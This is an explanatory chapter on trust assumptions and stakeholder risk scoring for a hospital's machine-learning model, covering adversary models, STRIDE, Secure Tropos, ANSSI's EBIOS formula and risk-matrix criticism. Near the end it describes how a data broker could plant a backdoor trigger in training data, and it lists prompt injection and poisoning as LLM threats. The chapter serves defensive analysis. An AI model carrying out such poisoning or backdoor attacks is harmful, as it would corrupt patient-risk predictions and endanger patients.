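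A hospital has to assume that someone will click a phishing link, and make sure that one click doesn't expose every patient's records. It can give staff physical security keys, which won't log in to a fake website, and limit each nurse's account to the patients on their own ward. A user is fully a weak link only if nothing else can stop their mistake from causing damage, which depends largely on the people who design the system.

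Alertness is still useful. A nurse who reports a strange phone call can warn the whole hospital, and a nurse can notice that a flag makes no sense for the patient in the bed, which no filter can do. But nurses have limited attention, and checking links leaves less of it for checking flags.

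## What it means to trust a stakeholder

In computer security, a trusted party is one whose failure can break the system. The hospital's cloud host is trusted in this sense because it could copy the patient records, even if nobody at the hospital has checked it. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this usage to the early years of the field, when trusted components were "those that can hurt you". A component was trustworthy only if it came with evidence that it would not fail.

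Designers therefore try to shorten the list of trusted parties. Buying income data by postcode, for example, means the broker no longer needs to be trusted with patients' names.

Philosophers use the word "trust" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so someone can trust a cheat or distrust an honest contractor. Most philosophers also separate trust from reliance. A nurse who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. Trusting people means accepting some vulnerability to them, so monitoring and constraining them more means trusting them less.

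Suppose the hospital's manager thinks badly of the cloud host and uses it only because it is cheap. The manager relies on the host, which is trusted in the security sense, but nobody has the attitude towards it that philosophers call trust.

In *Schneider on Security*, Schneider (2007) defines a computer system as trustworthy if it does everything its users expect and nothing else, and there is a compelling reason to believe this. By this definition, a readmission model that nobody has tested is not trustworthy, even if it works perfectly. ENISA instead treats trustworthiness as a property that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability may weaken.

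Gollmann would prefer security specialists to avoid the word "trust" where they can, partly because access rights often have little to do with trust. Partners in a research project give each other access to what the project needs, and withholding the rest doesn't imply distrust. Nor does limiting a nurse to the records of one ward.

The field will probably keep using the word "trust", but the hospital can at least write each trust assumption as a full sentence that names a party and an action. Instead of "we trust the host", it can write "the host will not read the records", which a team can investigate or make unnecessary.

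### Honest, curious and malicious parties

Cryptographers have standard assumptions about how a party may behave. The examples below come from federated learning, where the partner hospitals send updates to the network.

| Assumption | What the party may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Follow the agreed procedure and make no attempt to learn more | The network averages the partners' updates and deletes them |
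| Honest-but-curious, or semi-honest | Follow the procedure but analyse everything it receives | The network works out a patient's record from an update |
| Covert | Break the procedure, but only if it is unlikely to get caught | A partner overstates its number of records when nobody audits them |
| Malicious | Anything, including lying and dropping out | A partner sends false parameters to spoil the model |

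Parties collude when they pool their knowledge or coordinate their actions. Two curious partners can collude without breaking any rules of the procedure.

The labels describe a stakeholder's behaviour, not its character. If a criminal controls a partner's server, the hospital has to treat that partner as malicious, even if its staff are decent people.

Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert party in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They thought the honest-but-curious assumption suited only parties that essentially trust each other, and that protection against malicious parties was usually too slow to use. They also thought that many businesses would cheat if they could, but that getting caught would be too embarrassing to risk.

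Suppose two hospitals want to count the patients they have in common without showing each other their lists. In Aumann and Lindell's approach, the first hospital prepares the computation in a scrambled form that the second can run but not read. A dishonest first hospital could rig the computation to leak the second's list. To discourage this, the first hospital has to prepare ten copies, and the second opens nine at random, inspects them and runs the tenth. A single rigged copy goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened, so the first hospital is caught nine times out of ten. With two copies the chance of catching it is one in two, and the simplest version takes about twice the work of a method that assumes honest-but-curious parties.

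Even a one-in-two chance of being caught may be enough to deter cheating. If a hospital could gain 20,000 euros by cheating but would lose a contract worth 100,000 euros if caught, its expected loss is 50,000 euros, which is more than the gain. This doesn't deter a criminal who has taken over the hospital's server and doesn't mind if the hospital gets the blame.

Protection against malicious parties is stronger, but it doesn't guarantee that the data are genuine. Under the standard definition, given by Aumann and Lindell, a procedure is secure if a cheat can do no more harm than they could if an incorruptible referee collected everyone's data, computed the answer and handed it out. Even with the referee, a cheat could send false data or stop the others from getting their answer. A procedure can therefore be "secure against malicious parties" and still accept records of invented patients from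 a partner.

Researchers who design systems for joint training disagree about how far to trust the participants. *Citadel* (2021) trains a model in a cloud that neither the data owners nor the model's owner trusts. It assumes that these owners are honest-but-curious, since they have no incentive to hinder the training. *OmniLytics* (2021) is a design for a data market, and one of its examples is a model that predicts disease from patients' exam data. It allows for malicious data owners who supply faulty results.

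The difference makes some sense because the data owners in OmniLytics get paid. A partner hospital that will use the finished model has a reason to want it accurate, while one that charges for each record has a reason to send more records. But even a partner that wants a good model could leave out its failed operations.

### Papernot's four kinds of actor

These assumptions apply to parties one at a time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning, use "trust model" for the whole set. They sort the people around a deployed system into four classes:

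- Data owners own or look after the data and the environment where the system runs. For the readmission model, this is mainly the hospital network.
- System providers build the system and its algorithms, as the contract developer does.
- Consumers use the service. Here they are the nurses.
- Outsiders have some access to the system, perhaps by accident, or can influence what goes into it.

Each actor can be trusted, untrusted or partially trusted. A partially trusted actor is trusted to do or not do certain things. Papernot and colleagues don't recommend any particular trust model, because they think finding a set of good ones is probably impossible. They use the idea of a trust model to ask what each actor could do if it turned out to be bad.

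Papernot and colleagues rank an attacker's capabilities during training from weakest to strongest: reading the training data, adding to it, changing existing data, and tampering with the learning algorithm. They warn that someone who controls the learning algorithm is very hard to defend against. The broker can add data, while the contract developer can do all four.

The four classes are a useful start but too coarse for the hospital. "System providers" would probably have to cover both the developer and the cloud host, although the developer can legitimately change the model and the host should not touch it. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) separates the model's owner from the platform provider, and the people who supply training data from those who send in data to get a prediction. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative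 Learning* (2024) adds a company that runs a training service on someone else's cloud.

The broker doesn't fit well into any class in Papernot's list because it neither builds nor deploys the system. Patients might count as outsiders because what they tell a nurse can change the model's inputs, but that would put them in the same class as intruders. A team can fix this by splitting any class whose members need different assumptions.

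### Drawing the data flows

A common way to map trust is to draw the system as boxes joined by arrows. The boxes are people, programs and stores of data, and the arrows show data moving between them. The team then draws a trust boundary wherever an arrow passes between parties that it trusts differently. The hospital's diagram has at least these crossings:

- partner hospitals send patient records to the network
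- the network sends the broker a list of patients
- the broker sends back incomes
- the developer logs in from an outside office and changes records and code
- the network uploads records to the cloud host
- the host sends flags to the wards

At each crossing, the team asks what could go wrong. ENISA names STRIDE as one of the best-known methods of threat modelling. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, which make a handy checklist. For the broker's file of incomes, the questions might be:

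| Kind of threat | Question about the file |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone else send a file in the broker's name? |
| Tampering | Could someone change it on the way? |
| Repudiation | Could the broker later deny having sent it? |
| Information disclosure | Could someone intercept it and learn who has been in hospital? |
| Denial of service | What happens if it never arrives? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could opening it run a program on the hospital's server? |

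None of these questions covers whether the incomes are right. A genuine file that arrives intact and on time can still be full of guesses. The team has to add a question about accuracy, which it could easily forget because a checklist with six answers looks complete.

The result also depends on where the team draws boundaries. The developer works on the hospital's own server, so if the team draws a single boundary around the server, everything the developer's account does there looks internal. The account therefore needs a separate boundary.

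A data flow diagram also leaves out permission. The arrow from the network to the cloud host looks the same whether or not the partner hospitals agreed to the upload. The diagram doesn't show that the hospital relies on nurses to question a strange flag either, because a nurse's judgement isn't data.

### Recording who owns, delegates and trusts

Secure Tropos, a method by Paolo Giorgini, Fabio Massacci, John Mylopoulos and Nicola Zannone, starts with people and their agreements. The modelling language SI* grew out of it. In *Requirements engineering meets trust management* (Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues, 2004), the analyst first records who trusts whom, then checks the actual delegations against that record. The paper illustrates the method with a healthcare case.

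In *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation*, Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2005) refined the method after a large study of how Italian public bodies comply with privacy law. They found they had been using one word for two kinds of delegation.

When a partner hospital lets the network use its records, it delegates permission, so the network may do *at most* what the partner allows, and may do nothing. When the network asks the developer to train the model, it delegates execution, so the developer must do *at least* that. Trust takes the same two forms. The partner needs to believe that the network won't exceed its permission, and the network needs to believe that the developer will train the model.

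The two kinds of trust extend in opposite directions, the first to smaller sets of actions and the second to larger ones. If the network trusts the developer to do at least the whole nightly update, it also trusts the developer to do each step. If a partner trusts the network to use at most the patients' ages, it also trusts the network to use at most the full record, which includes those ages.

The analyst enters all this as simple facts, and a program applies rules to them. Two rules build chains of trust:

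1. A has a chain of trust to B if A trusts B.
2. A has a chain of trust to C if A trusts B and B has a chain of trust to C.

Similar rules build chains of delegation, and the program then looks for any that lack a matching chain of trust. For example, if the partner lets the network use its records and the network passes them to the cloud host, the program flags the delegation unless it finds a chain of trust from the partner to the host.

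The program treats as false anything it can't derive from the facts. If nobody has recorded that the network trusts its host, the program treats that trust as absent. This is probably the method's most useful feature, because an unwritten assumption shows up as a gap that someone has to deal with.

The program can also find tasks assigned to someone who lacks permission to do them. Suppose the network tells the developer to link records across hospitals to find patients who were readmitted elsewhere. If no partner has agreed to linking, the developer cannot lawfully carry out this duty. Someone can also have permission without a task, such as an engineer who keeps access to the records after moving to another project.

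Giorgini and colleagues accept that organisations often have to delegate to parties they don't trust, and they propose monitoring as the remedy. If the network trusts an auditor and the auditor watches the developer, the program accepts the monitoring in place of trust in the developer. If the developer passes the work on, whoever receives it has to be monitored too.

Auditing works better for execution than for permission. An auditor who notices that the developer skipped last night's update can have it run this morning, but can't undo the copying of patient records. The auditor may also need to see the records, which gives the hospital another party that could leak them.

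Each method misses threats that the other reveals. Secure Tropos covers only the parties the analyst has named, so it won't reveal the threat of a stranger who sends a file in the broker's name. The data flow diagram prompts the analyst to ask whether the file really came from the broker, but it won't show that the partners never approved the cloud host.

### Who relies on whom at the hospital

The matrix below combines the two methods. The data flows show which parties can affect each other, and the cells list the least each party must do or the most it may do. A star means that the party on the left has no direct agreement with the party it relies on. The broker, the developer and the host have no rows because they rely on the network mainly for payment.

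| Who relies | On the network | On partners | On the broker | On the developer | On the cloud host | On nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | At least: send complete records | At least: supply correct incomes. At most: use the patient list for this | At least: train the model as agreed. At most: use records for this project | At least: keep the model running. At most: store and process records | At least: question odd flags. At most: open their own patients' records |
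| Partners | At most: use records for this model | – | – | At most: use records for this model* | At most: store and process records* | – |
| Nurses | At least: provide a tested model | At least: send complete records* | At least: supply correct incomes* | At least: train the model as agreed* | At least: keep the model running* | – |
| Patients | At least: call those at risk. At most: use records for care and this model | At most: share what the model needs | At most: look up incomes* | At most: use records for this project* | At most: store and process records* | At least: question odd flags |

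Nine of the 19 filled cells have a star. Patients have three, and they probably don't know that the broker exists. A star means that the party on the left depends on the network to have chosen well. This isn't necessarily a fault, since nobody expects a patient to negotiate with a cloud company.

A nurse who acts on a flag relies on everyone who contributed to it, and may get the blame if it is wrong. The nurses' row is easy to overlook because nurses seem to be the ones receiving trust.

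A matrix this size takes an afternoon to fill in and needs no special software. Secure Tropos becomes more useful when there are dozens of parties and the starred cells depend on long chains.

### Does trust pass along a chain?

Suppose the partner trusts the network, the network trusts the cloud host, and the host trusts a maintenance firm that services its computers. Under the rules of Secure Tropos, the partner has a chain of trust to the maintenance firm, so the program raises no flag, even though the partner may not know that this chain exists.

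The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that trust usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. Here, the partner trusts the network to use its records only for this model. That doesn't mean the partner should also trust the network to choose a safe cloud host, since the network might do one well but not the other.

Secure Tropos deals with part of this problem. It records trust separately for each service and separates execution from permission, so the network can trust the host to stay online without trusting it not to read the records. But the rules have no separate entry for trusting someone's choice of contractors, so they treat anyone who trusts the network with the records as also accepting its judgement of other people.

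One remedy would be to limit the number of links. Giorgini and colleagues leave this out for simplicity, and mention that these limits mattered less in their case studies than conditions like "only to members of the same office". The partner could set a similar condition and let the network pass records only to contractors named in their agreement. The maintenance firm would then have to be named there too, or the host would have to keep it away from readable records.

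In the security sense, however, trust does pass along the chain. If the maintenance firm can read the partner's records, it can leak them. The partner may have confidence in no one beyond the network and still be exposed to a technician it has never heard of. The rules of Secure Tropos are therefore good for tracing who could do harm, but less reliable for deciding whether the partner should feel safe.

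### Several failures at once

Suppose each of five parties has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that these events are independent. If all five hold the same patient list, any one of them can leak it. The chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If the hospital instead splits the secret so that a thief needs two particular parties, the chance that both are compromised is

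0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

The second figure is 240 times smaller, which is why security designers like arrangements that need two failures. But that figure depends heavily on the parties failing independently. Suppose all five use the same login service, which has a 1% chance of being compromised, and that compromising it would compromise all of them. Suppose also that each party's other risks are lower, so that its total risk is still 2%.

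| What has to happen | Independent parties | Shared login service |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five is compromised | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Two named parties are both compromised | 0.04% | 1.0% |

The shared service makes the double failure about 25 times more likely. It slightly improves the other figure because bad events now tend to happen in the same year, but in that year the hospital loses everyone at once.

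Shared suppliers are common. The hospital's developer and its cloud host could easily both use LiteLLM, the library behind the Mercor breach, without knowing it. The matrix wouldn't show this because the library's authors aren't in it. The hospital should ask each party which companies supply its logins, its main software and its maintenance, then look for names that appear twice.

Parties can also fail together on purpose, by colluding. Five parties form ten pairs, and the hospital should ask what each pair could do that neither member could do alone.

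For example, the network replaces patients' names with numbers before uploading the records to the cloud host, but leaves in their household incomes. The host doesn't know who the patients are, but the broker does because it supplied the incomes. If one record shows an income of 31,482 euros, the two companies together can probably match it to a name. Rounding incomes to the nearest 5,000 euros before the upload would make this much harder and would hardly affect the model.

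The partners could do something similar in federated learning. In the earlier example, the averaged value for one parameter was 0.32. A had contributed 0.15 and B 0.12, so if they share these numbers with each other, they can work out that C contributed 0.05. If they also know that C holds a fifth of the records, they can calculate that C returned 0.25. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this because A and B need only their own numbers and the result that everyone receives. With 20 partners, 19 would have to collude to work out the last one's contribution.

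Citadel's threat model includes data owners who collude to obtain the model and train it on their own. A design that treats each owner as only curious and considers owners separately would miss this threat.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

ENISA's footnote about secure data sources is a trust assumption about every data owner and broker, although it names none of them and ENISA's own threat table contradicts it. In the form used for the matrix, the assumption would be that the partners will send complete records and the broker will send correct incomes. Few people would object to the footnote, but someone at the hospital might well object to the assumption when it is written out this way.

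ENISA makes a similar assumption when it describes ships' and aircraft's broadcasts of their own positions as data from a "trustful" operator. But a smuggler has a reason to broadcast a false position. ENISA may have had doubts too, since it puts "trustful" in quotation marks.

Technical terms can also hide assumptions. *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (2021) argues that much of the literature implies that federated learning protects privacy, when by itself it offers at best "a semblance of privacy". A partner that joins because its records stay on its premises is assuming that the coordinator won't try to reconstruct them from the model updates it sends. The paper distinguishes between protecting what a partner sends and protecting what the finished model reveals. Encryption does only the first, so by the paper's standard, a system that relies on encryption alone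 should not be called "privacy-preserving".

The hospital can find such assumptions by taking each security objective and supposing that one party does the worst it can. If the objective is still met, the hospital doesn't need to trust that party for it. Otherwise, there is a trust assumption, which the team should write down with the party's name.

Citadel explains its trust assumptions fairly well. It states that the owners must trust Intel's protected hardware and attestation service, as well as TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used programs for building models. It justifies trusting TensorFlow and PyTorch on the grounds that many people inspect them in public. Public inspection gives some assurance, but it did not protect LiteLLM, which was also public.

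The Citadel paper acknowledges that a model's owner could, in theory, design the model to memorise its training records. The data owners couldn't easily check for this, because Citadel keeps the model secret from them. A partner hospital could therefore ask for an independent expert to inspect the training code before contributing any records.

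## How stakeholders are scored

A small team can't investigate every cell in the matrix of who relies on whom at once. ANSSI offers a way to choose where to start. In *EBIOS Risk Manager*, the team gives each stakeholder four ratings from 1 to 4 and combines them into a "threat level":

threat level = (dependency × penetration) / (cyber maturity × trust)

The organisation's exposure is made up of dependency, which is how much it needs the stakeholder, and penetration, which is how far the stakeholder can get into its systems. The stakeholder's reliability is made up of cyber maturity and trust. Trust here covers only the stakeholder's intentions, so it is much narrower than trust in the security sense.

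| Rating | Dependency | Penetration | Cyber maturity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not needed for strategic functions | No access, or an ordinary user's access to computers and phones | Applies security rules case by case; might not cope with an incident | Nobody can assess its intentions |
| 2 | Useful | Administrator access to users' computers, or entry to the buildings | Follows the rules without an overall policy; reacts to problems | Neutral intentions |
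| 3 | Essential, but replaceable | Administrator access to servers that hold data or run applications | Has an overall policy and tries to anticipate some risks | Known and probably good intentions |
| 4 | Essential, with no substitute in the short term | Administrator access to core infrastructure, or entry to server rooms | Manages its risks proactively | Intentions fully known and compatible with the organisation's |

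### The vaccine maker's suppliers

In ANSSI's example of the vaccine maker, the IT contractor's threat level is (3 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 3.

| Stakeholder | Dependency | Penetration | Maturity | Trust | Threat level | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT contractor | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Danger |
| Laboratories | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | Control |
| Equipment suppliers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Control |
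| Chemical suppliers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | Control |
| Universities | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Control |
| Healthcare institutions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | Watch |
| Wholesalers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | Watch |
| Regulators | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | Watch |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | Borderline |

The danger zone starts at a score of 2.5, the control zone at 0.9 and the watch zone at 0.2. The company should get every stakeholder out of the danger zone or refuse to deal with that stakeholder. It should monitor and audit those in the control zone, and can accept those in the watch zone as they are. Stakeholders below 0.2 need no action. The pharmacies' exact score is 0.17, so they are in the watch zone only if the team rounds it up to 0.2.

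A team can set the danger threshold by imagining a stakeholder it would only just accept, and the control threshold by looking at past attacks on similar organisations. A team without that experience can use a default split. The 10% of stakeholders with the highest scores go in the danger zone, the next 40% in the control zone, the next 40% in the watch zone, and the last 10% are out of scope. The vaccine maker's thresholds come close to this split. The team should use the split to set the thresholds once, then keep them fixed. If it recalculated them after every round of improvements, some stakeholders would always be in the danger zone, however safe everyone had become.

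*EBIOS Risk Manager* suggests that a team might tolerate a stakeholder in the danger zone if its maturity and trust are both at least 3. With a threshold of 2.5, this exception can never apply, because a stakeholder with those ratings scores at most (4 × 4) / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.8, which is outside the danger zone.

The zones also determine how far down the supply chain to look. The team starts with stakeholders that deal directly with the system (rank 1). If one is in the control zone, the team also assesses its suppliers (rank 2). If it is in the danger zone, the team continues to rank 3. For an AI company that bought training data from Mercor, Mercor would have been at rank 1, the LiteLLM library at rank 2 and the Trivy security tool, where the attack began, at rank 3. The AI company would have assessed Trivy only if it had already put Mercor in the danger zone.

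The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a security measure would lower a stakeholder's threat level. According to *EBIOS Risk Manager*, auditing the IT contractor and following up on its security plan should raise its maturity from 2 to 3, which lowers its threat level from 3 to 2. Sending the laboratories less data should lower their threat level from 2.25 to 1.5. ANSSI expects this work to take 9 to 12 months. In its 2024 guide, ANSSI warns teams not to lower a score until the measure is in place.

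The team rates the severity of an attack separately from the threat level, and in the example the two rankings differ. The IT contractor has the highest threat level, but stealing research through it gets a severity of 3 out of 4. Sabotaging vaccine production through an equipment supplier with a threat level of only 2 gets a 4.

### Scoring the hospital

The ratings below are illustrative. The hospital cannot quickly replace its partners' records or its cloud host. The contract developer and the host can administer the project's servers and storage. The nurses can enter the buildings, and so can the partners' doctors, who hold clinics there. The broker has no access to the hospital's computers, and the hospital knows almost nothing about the broker's security or intentions.

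| Party | Dependency | Penetration | Maturity | Trust | Threat level | Without trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner hospitals | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Broker | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Developer | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Cloud host | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Nurses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

With the vaccine maker's thresholds, all five parties are in the control zone. The default split doesn't work here, because 10% of five parties is half a party and three parties tie for the highest score. *EBIOS Risk Manager* also recommends separate maps for internal and external stakeholders, so a careful team would not rank the nurses against the broker.

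The last column leaves out trust, which ANSSI allows when an attacker would use a stakeholder only as an intermediary. For example, a thief can use the developer's stolen password whatever the developer's intentions. Leaving out trust moves the broker from joint first to last. It had ranked high because the hospital couldn't assess its intentions, and the formula scores unknown intentions as the worst kind.

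Both calculations are useful because a party that might cheat the hospital poses a different problem from one that a thief might exploit. ANSSI's 2024 guide seems to favour using the score for the second problem. It renames the threat level "dangerousness", says the score implies no ill will on the stakeholder's part, and prefers objective criteria to subjective ones. But it keeps trust among the criteria, which requires a team to rate a stakeholder's intentions, and that judgement is highly subjective.

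A team that leaves trust out of the score should leave it out for every party it compares. If the hospital left it out only for the cloud host, the host's score would rise from 1.3 to 4, moving it from joint last to first, although nothing about the host had changed. The team would also need new thresholds, because removing trust from the denominator raises a score or leaves it the same.

The penetration rating measures access to computers and buildings, so a supplier that only sends files gets a 1. That works for a supplier of chemicals or office chairs, but it misses a risk that matters particularly for AI. The hospital trains its model on the broker's files, so the broker can change how the model behaves without logging in. The team could adapt the scale, as ANSSI encourages, and give a 3 to anyone who supplies training data. The broker's threat level would then be 6, three times the developer's.

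### Multiplying ratings

A rating of 4 means more access than a rating of 2, but not twice as much. Numbers that show only an order are called ordinal, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. Wolters Kluwer makes the same point about temperature, noting that 70 degrees isn't twice as hot as 35.

The team can test the formula by changing the numbers but keeping their order. For example, it could keep its judgements about the hospital's parties the same but label the four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 1, 3, 4 and 5.

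| Party | Levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Levels 1, 2, 4, 8 | Levels 1, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner hospitals | 1.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Broker | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Developer | 2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Cloud host | 1.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Nurses | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The developer ranks joint first, then clearly first, then third, even though nothing we know about it has changed. The ranking therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of labels. ANSSI would need a reason to think that each step on its scales is worth about what the numbers imply, and it is hard to imagine one for a rating like "neutral intentions".

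Small disagreements can also change the ranking. If one member of the team rates the developer's maturity at 3 instead of 2, the developer's threat level falls from 2 to 1.3, which moves it from joint first to joint last. People probably disagree most about ratings in the middle of a scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to AI risks on a scale of 1 to 5. They mostly agreed about who is highly vulnerable but diverged on the middle ratings. They were answering a different question from ANSSI's, but similar disagreement would affect many of the ratings in the vaccine example, where 23 of the 36 are a 2 or a 3.

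### Ties and joint failures

There are 256 ways to fill in the four ratings but only 33 possible scores, so very different parties often tie. The developer, the broker and the nurses all have a threat level of 2, but this score doesn't show that they need different safeguards. The hospital should limit what the developer can change, check the broker's figures and give the nurses security keys.

Careful organisations may get even more tied scores, because they tend to give the most access to their most reliable suppliers, and high exposure and high reliability cancel out in the formula. That is why the cloud host, which could read everything, scores no higher than a partner hospital.

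*Obérisk*, a version of the method developed at the defence company Thales, plots exposure and reliability on separate axes. The cloud host would be plotted at 16 and 12 and the partner hospitals at 8 and 6, so they would no longer appear tied. ANSSI's own chart also marks each stakeholder's exposure and reliability in bands, but a manager in a hurry may look only at the score.

Joint failures are harder to fix because the formula scores each party alone. No score reflects the chance that the broker and the cloud host match incomes to names, or that the developer and the host share a login service. Looking at rank 2 suppliers might reveal a shared one, but only if somebody compares the lists.

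ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* warns that flaws which seem insignificant individually can have heavy consequences when attackers combine them. In a later workshop, the team draws the steps of an attack, and the 2024 guide lets it mark steps that an attacker needs in combination. But the team normally draws attacks only through stakeholders it has already selected as critical, so two suppliers in the watch zone that are each harmless alone would probably never reach that stage.

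### Criticism and defence

The best-known criticism of this kind of scoring concerns risk matrices, tables that turn a rating for likelihood and a rating for severity into a priority. Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

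Suppose the hospital counts a likelihood of at least 50% a year as high, and a loss of at least 50,000 euros as high.

| Event | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss per year | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker sends a bad file | 40% (low) | 40,000 euros (low) | 16,000 euros | Low |
| Short outage at the host | 60% (high) | 10,000 euros (low) | 6,000 euros | Medium |

The bad file causes more loss on average but gets the lower rating. Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because the categories are open to interpretation.

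The complaints about ties and subjective inputs also apply to ANSSI's formula, but Cox's figure of 10% doesn't, because the formula isn't a risk matrix. Cox also noted that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. The vaccine example isn't such a test of ANSSI's formula, because ANSSI invented both the company and its ratings.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ratings with real quantities, expressed as ranges and probabilities. The hospital might estimate a 1% to 5% chance each year that someone misuses the developer's access, with a loss of 300,000 to 2 million euros, which gives an expected loss of 3,000 to 100,000 euros a year. For the broker, a 5% to 20% chance of losing 10,000 to 50,000 euros gives an expected loss of 500 to 10,000 euros a year. These numbers can validly be multiplied, and the width of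 the ranges shows how uncertain the hospital is. But a small hospital would be guessing at every number, and a guess in euros can look more scientific than it is.

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices because they keep workshops on track, draw managers' attention to the highest priorities and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them.

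ANSSI similarly defends the formula as generic and suited to a preliminary assessment, and the analysis as an aid to decisions that the project's managers still have to make. In the vaccine example, the project manager drops the universities and the chemical suppliers from further study, although both are in the control zone. Under the 2024 guide, teams should also write down the reasons for each rating so that someone else can review them.

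This is a good defence of using the score to decide whom to examine first, since a team has to start somewhere and can correct a poor order later. It is a weaker defence of the zones, because a team may stop examining a stakeholder once it has been placed in one. A stakeholder in the watch zone stays out of the attack scenarios, and one in the danger zone may lose its contract. The hospital has five parties and can look at each at least briefly, so it should use the scores only to set the order. A company with 500 suppliers can't look at them all, but it could examine a few low-scoring ones at random to see what the formula misses.

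### Saying what an attacker could do

The Intel method, by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, uses no ratings. The team states what an attacker might have been able to do to each outside component, such as a dataset or a trained model, before it arrived. The most cautious assumption is that the attacker had full control. The team can assume less control if it has a reason, such as a record of where the data came from, the supplier's reputation, or many researchers having studied the component.

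For the hospital, the statements might look like this. The last two rows extend the idea from components to services and users.

| Source | What an attacker there could do | What would justify a narrower assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Partner hospital's records | Add false records or leave some out, without seeing other partners' records | Its totals match what it reported to a health authority |
| Broker's incomes | Change any income, and so make limited changes to the whole dataset | A sample matches what patients say they earn |
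| Developer's finished model | Read and change every parameter | Someone else has rebuilt the model from the same data |
| Cloud host's computers | Read and change records and model, or switch them off | Confidential computing, which would leave the host able to observe how often the model runs and to switch it off |
| Nurses' accounts | Enter invented patients and study the model's answers | The screen shows a flag instead of a percentage |

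"Change any income" is more useful to a security team than a score of "2" because people can check whether it is true, and it suggests what to do. Two people might still disagree about whether a supplier's reputation is a good enough reason, but they would know what they disagreed about.

The team then compares the statements with what each known attack requires. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs. The broker has both because it supplies incomes for training and later for each new patient. It could report an unusual income for people it expects to stay healthy, so that a sufficiently complex model learns to treat that income as a sign of low risk. Later it could send the same income for anyone it wanted the model to miss. The broker's penetration rating of 1 does not show that this attack is possible.

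This approach also catches some joint failures. The team puts everything that attackers could do into one list, so a backdoor would still count as possible if the broker could alter only the training data and someone else could alter only the inputs. The basic comparison doesn't cover whether the two would cooperate, so it can raise false alarms, although the team can keep separate lists for different attackers. The comparison also finds only attacks that someone has already described, so it would miss the matching of incomes to names if nobody had described that attack.

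This method only classifies attacks as possible or impossible, so it doesn't help a team that finds 30 possible attacks choose between them. The team could use ANSSI's score to decide which supplier's statements to write first, then use those statements instead of the score.

### A risk matrix for language models

Whereas ANSSI scores the parties that bring risk, *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) scores threats and marks which groups of stakeholders each one concerns. Its matrix covers ten threats to applications built on large language models, taken from a list by OWASP, a software security organisation. The three groups are developers who fine-tune a model, developers who build on another company's model, and end users. For example, overreliance on the model's answers concerns only end users, and model theft concerns only developers who fine-tune.

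The general matrix leaves the scores blank for each organisation to fill in. Pankajakshan and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on an invented university whose chatbot answers questions from students and staff. They rate eight factors for likelihood, such as the attacker's skill and how easy the weakness is to find, and eight for impact, such as lost confidentiality and financial damage. They score each factor from 0 to 9 and average the ratings instead of multiplying them.

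| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6.75 (high) | 4.5 (medium) | High |
| Poisoned training data | 4.25 (medium) | 5.5 (medium) | Medium |

Pankajakshan and colleagues conclude that the university could deal with prompt injection first. That seems sensible for a chatbot that any student can question, but the decimal places make the scores look more reliable than they are. They write that prompt injection would disclose "minimal non-sensitive data", but in the scoring table they rate the same loss as "extensive critical data disclosed". Averaging ordinal ratings also has some of the same problems as multiplying them. An attack that completely destroyed a model's integrity, but didn't affect confidentiality, availability or accountability, would get 9, 0, 0 and 0, averaging to a technical impact of only 2.25.

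The likelihood score is an average of eight factors, so changing one has little effect. This makes the score more stable than ANSSI's but also slow to reflect new evidence. Pankajakshan and colleagues gave poisoning the lowest possible rating for opportunity, meaning that an attacker needs full access or expensive resources. That rating looks too low given later experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. But raising it from 0 to 9 would increase the likelihood only from 4.25 to about 5.4, which is still medium.

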